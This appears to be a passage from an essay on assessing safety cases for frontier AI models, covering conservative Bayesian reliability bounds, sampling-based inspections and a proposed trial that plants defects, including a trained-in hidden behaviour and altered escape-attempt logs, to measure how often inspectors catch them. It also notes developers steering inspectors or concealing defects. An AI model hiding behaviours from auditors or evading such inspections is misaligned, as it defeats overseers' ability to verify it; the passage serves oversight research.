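Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which good results reduced confidence. In one, an assessor starts out 99.6 per cent confident that the system is reliable enough. After 17,921 tests without a failure, confidence drops to 66.8 per cent. The perfect record could mean that the system is very reliable, or that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, cannot detect failures. The assessor now puts the chance of a faulty oracle at 47 per cent, up from 0.6 per cent. Because the assessor believes that a faulty oracle and an unreliable system tend to occur together, the tests lower confidence in the system. Littlewood and Wright searched for such cases deliberately, and took no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce them.

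Assessors can guard against overconfidence with conservative Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule requires a starting probability for every possible failure rate, which experts can rarely supply. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, asked for only one statement, such as "I am 99 per cent confident that this system fails less than once in 2,000 demands". They then calculated the worst result consistent with it. Before any tests, the worst case is that the system fails exactly once in 2,000 demands if the expert is right, and every time if the expert is wrong. If *x* is the expert's doubt and *y* the claimed failure rate, the chance that the system fails on the next demand is at most

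*y*(1 − *x*) + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

With a doubt of 1 per cent, this comes to about one in 95, far worse than one in 2,000. The expert's small doubt accounts for most of that figure. To claim one failure in 1,000 on judgement alone, the expert would need to be 99.91 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000.

Testing quickly improves the bound, because a system that always fails would fail its first test. After 50 tests without a failure, the worst-case chance of failure is about one in 1,750, and after 1,000 it is about one in 1,980. It never gets better than one in 2,000 unless the expert thinks the system might have no faults. If the expert thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of that, 1,000 clean tests bring the worst case to about one in 5,300. A signed self-assessment is therefore weak support on its own, even when the signatory is 99 per cent sure, but fairly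 few genuine tests can make it much stronger.

Bishop and colleagues assumed, however, that the tests resemble real use, that their results are independent and that the oracle, which decides whether each test passed, is perfect. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor put a 5 per cent chance on the tests being positively correlated, so that one success makes the next more likely. This could happen if the tests were all unusually easy or the oracle missed every failure. As clean tests accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs rises, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero.

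Even a very reliable system fails occasionally, so after enough tests a spotless record becomes surprising for any system with faults, unless the tests can't reveal them. A suspicion that the tests are inadequate may begin at 5 per cent, but it eventually becomes the best explanation. In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao showed that a run without failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a run with a few. They also concluded that testing is futile if the assessor has too little confidence in the system beforehand. These are worst cases, and an assessor doesn't need to accept them if they can rule out easy tests and undetected failures. An inspectorate that reports clean results year after year should still check whether its methods can detect problems.

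### Where the positions part

People who disagree about the two-tier design mostly accept the arithmetic but would use different numbers in it. They differ on four points, and evidence could change their minds on each.

Supporters and critics of sampling disagree about whether claims can be separated. Supporters assume that most serious defects sit inside individual claims, where an inspector can find them. Critics think the worst ones lie in the reasoning between claims or in hazards that nobody listed. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes independent support from joint support. Tests and a formal proof may each support a claim on their own, so some confidence remains if one turns out to be worthless. That protection is missing when each claim covers a different hazard, because the conclusion then depends on all of them.

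Researchers could investigate this by collecting defects found after a safety case was signed and recording where each one was. If 10 per cent were outside the listed claims, a clean inspection with a *D* of 0.95 for the rest would leave a 6 per cent risk in the example. If 90 per cent were outside, the remaining risk would be 28 per cent, and sampling claims would be nearly pointless. Defects in the links between claims would count as listed if the inspector sampled whole lines of argument, so researchers could also use these records to estimate how much that method helps.

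People also disagree about the size of *q*. Those who trust document reviews assume that a competent inspector will recognise most defects from the evidence in the safety case. Evaluators who ask for access to the model assume that, without it, *q* is close to zero for the model's hidden properties. In the example, bringing the remaining risk below 5 per cent requires a *q* of about 0.74 if the inspector examines 124 claims, but only about 0.23 if the inspector examines all 400. AuditBench gives a rough idea of *q* for hidden behaviours, but only for investigators who can query the model. Measuring *q* for each kind of claim and level of access would largely settle the dispute. If inspectors with only documents did nearly as well as those with the weights, the case for deeper access would weaken considerably.

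The statistical argument assumes that the list is complete and that the developer can't influence which items are drawn. Embedded evaluators who agree with the developer on what to examine rely instead on experts knowing where to look. Experts may well find more defects than a random sample would, but if the developer can steer them away from every defect, *D* is zero and the risk stays at 30 per cent.

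Inspectors could compare random selection with judgement in a single inspection by choosing some claims each way. They would also examine items from the developer's internal records that it had left off its list. If the items chosen by judgement had defects far more often than the random ones, inspectors should spend most of their time on items chosen by judgement. If the missing items were worse than the listed ones, the developer should no longer compile the list.

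Penalties affect the starting risk of 30 per cent rather than *D*. Supporters of deterrence assume that a developer facing real consequences writes a better safety case. If that brought the starting risk down to 10 per cent, a clean result from even a weak inspection, with a *D* of 0.54, would leave a risk of only 5 per cent. Sceptics expect developers to treat fines as a cost of business, or to get better at hiding defects.

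Consequences also matter after a failed inspection. In the example with 1,000 safety cases, only 2 per cent of released models have a serious defect if developers hold back the 285 that fail. If they release those too, the figure is 30 per cent, the same as without an inspector. A lasting fall in the defect rate in random samples, after a developer has had to delay a release because of a bad inspection, would be evidence of deterrence. With about five frontier developers, though, it could easily have other causes. Fewer defects on the list but more outside it would suggest concealment instead.

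### A trial with planted defects

The quantity *q* is the easiest of these to measure directly. Researchers could plant known defects in a complete, real safety case and count how many the inspectors find. AuditBench did something similar for hidden behaviours in models.

A developer could supply the safety case for an older model, along with the model, its logs and its test records. A separate team would then plant several kinds of defect. It might alter a log so that the number of escape attempts no longer matches the claim. It might cite sandbox tests that used a weaker model than the one in the run, so that the evidence is true but doesn't support the conclusion. It could delete a hazard and everything written about it. To create a false claim of absence, it could train a hidden behaviour into the model and keep the statement that a search had found none.

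Before the trial, the developer's own reviewers should check the altered safety case, and the team should keep only the defects those reviewers miss. The trial would then measure *q* for defects that self-assessment misses, which is the value the calculation requires.

The organisers would randomly assign inspection teams to one of four levels of access: documents only, black-box, partial internal or white-box. Every team would get the same number of hours and examine the same claims, so that chance differences in which claims are sampled don't affect the measured *q*. The inspectors should not know how many defects there are, or whether their copy has any. Some teams would receive an unaltered copy, to give a rough false-alarm rate. A finding would count only if the team identified the defective claim and explained what was wrong with it, under rules the organisers had fixed in advance.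 Omitted hazards need a separate score, because no claim on the list contains them.

The trial would need only about 42 attempts at each level of access to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a *q* of 0.3 from a *q* of 0.6 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Five teams with ten defects each would provide 50 attempts. But members of one team share skills and blind spots, so their ten attempts are not independent, and adding teams would help more than adding defects. If inspectors with only documents found none of 30 planted hidden behaviours, the rule of three would put their *q* below about 10 per cent, again treating the attempts as independent.

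Planted defects may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and inspectors who know they are in a trial may look more carefully than usual. A regulator could reduce the second problem by planting some defects in ordinary inspections, keeping a sealed list of them, and removing them before anyone relied on the safety case. The results would also help to estimate how many real defects each inspection missed. If inspectors found 12 of 20 planted defects and six real ones, they probably found about 60 per cent of the real ones too, which would suggest that there were ten in total and four remained undiscovered. If they found none of the planted defects, a clean report on everything else should raise confidence very little.
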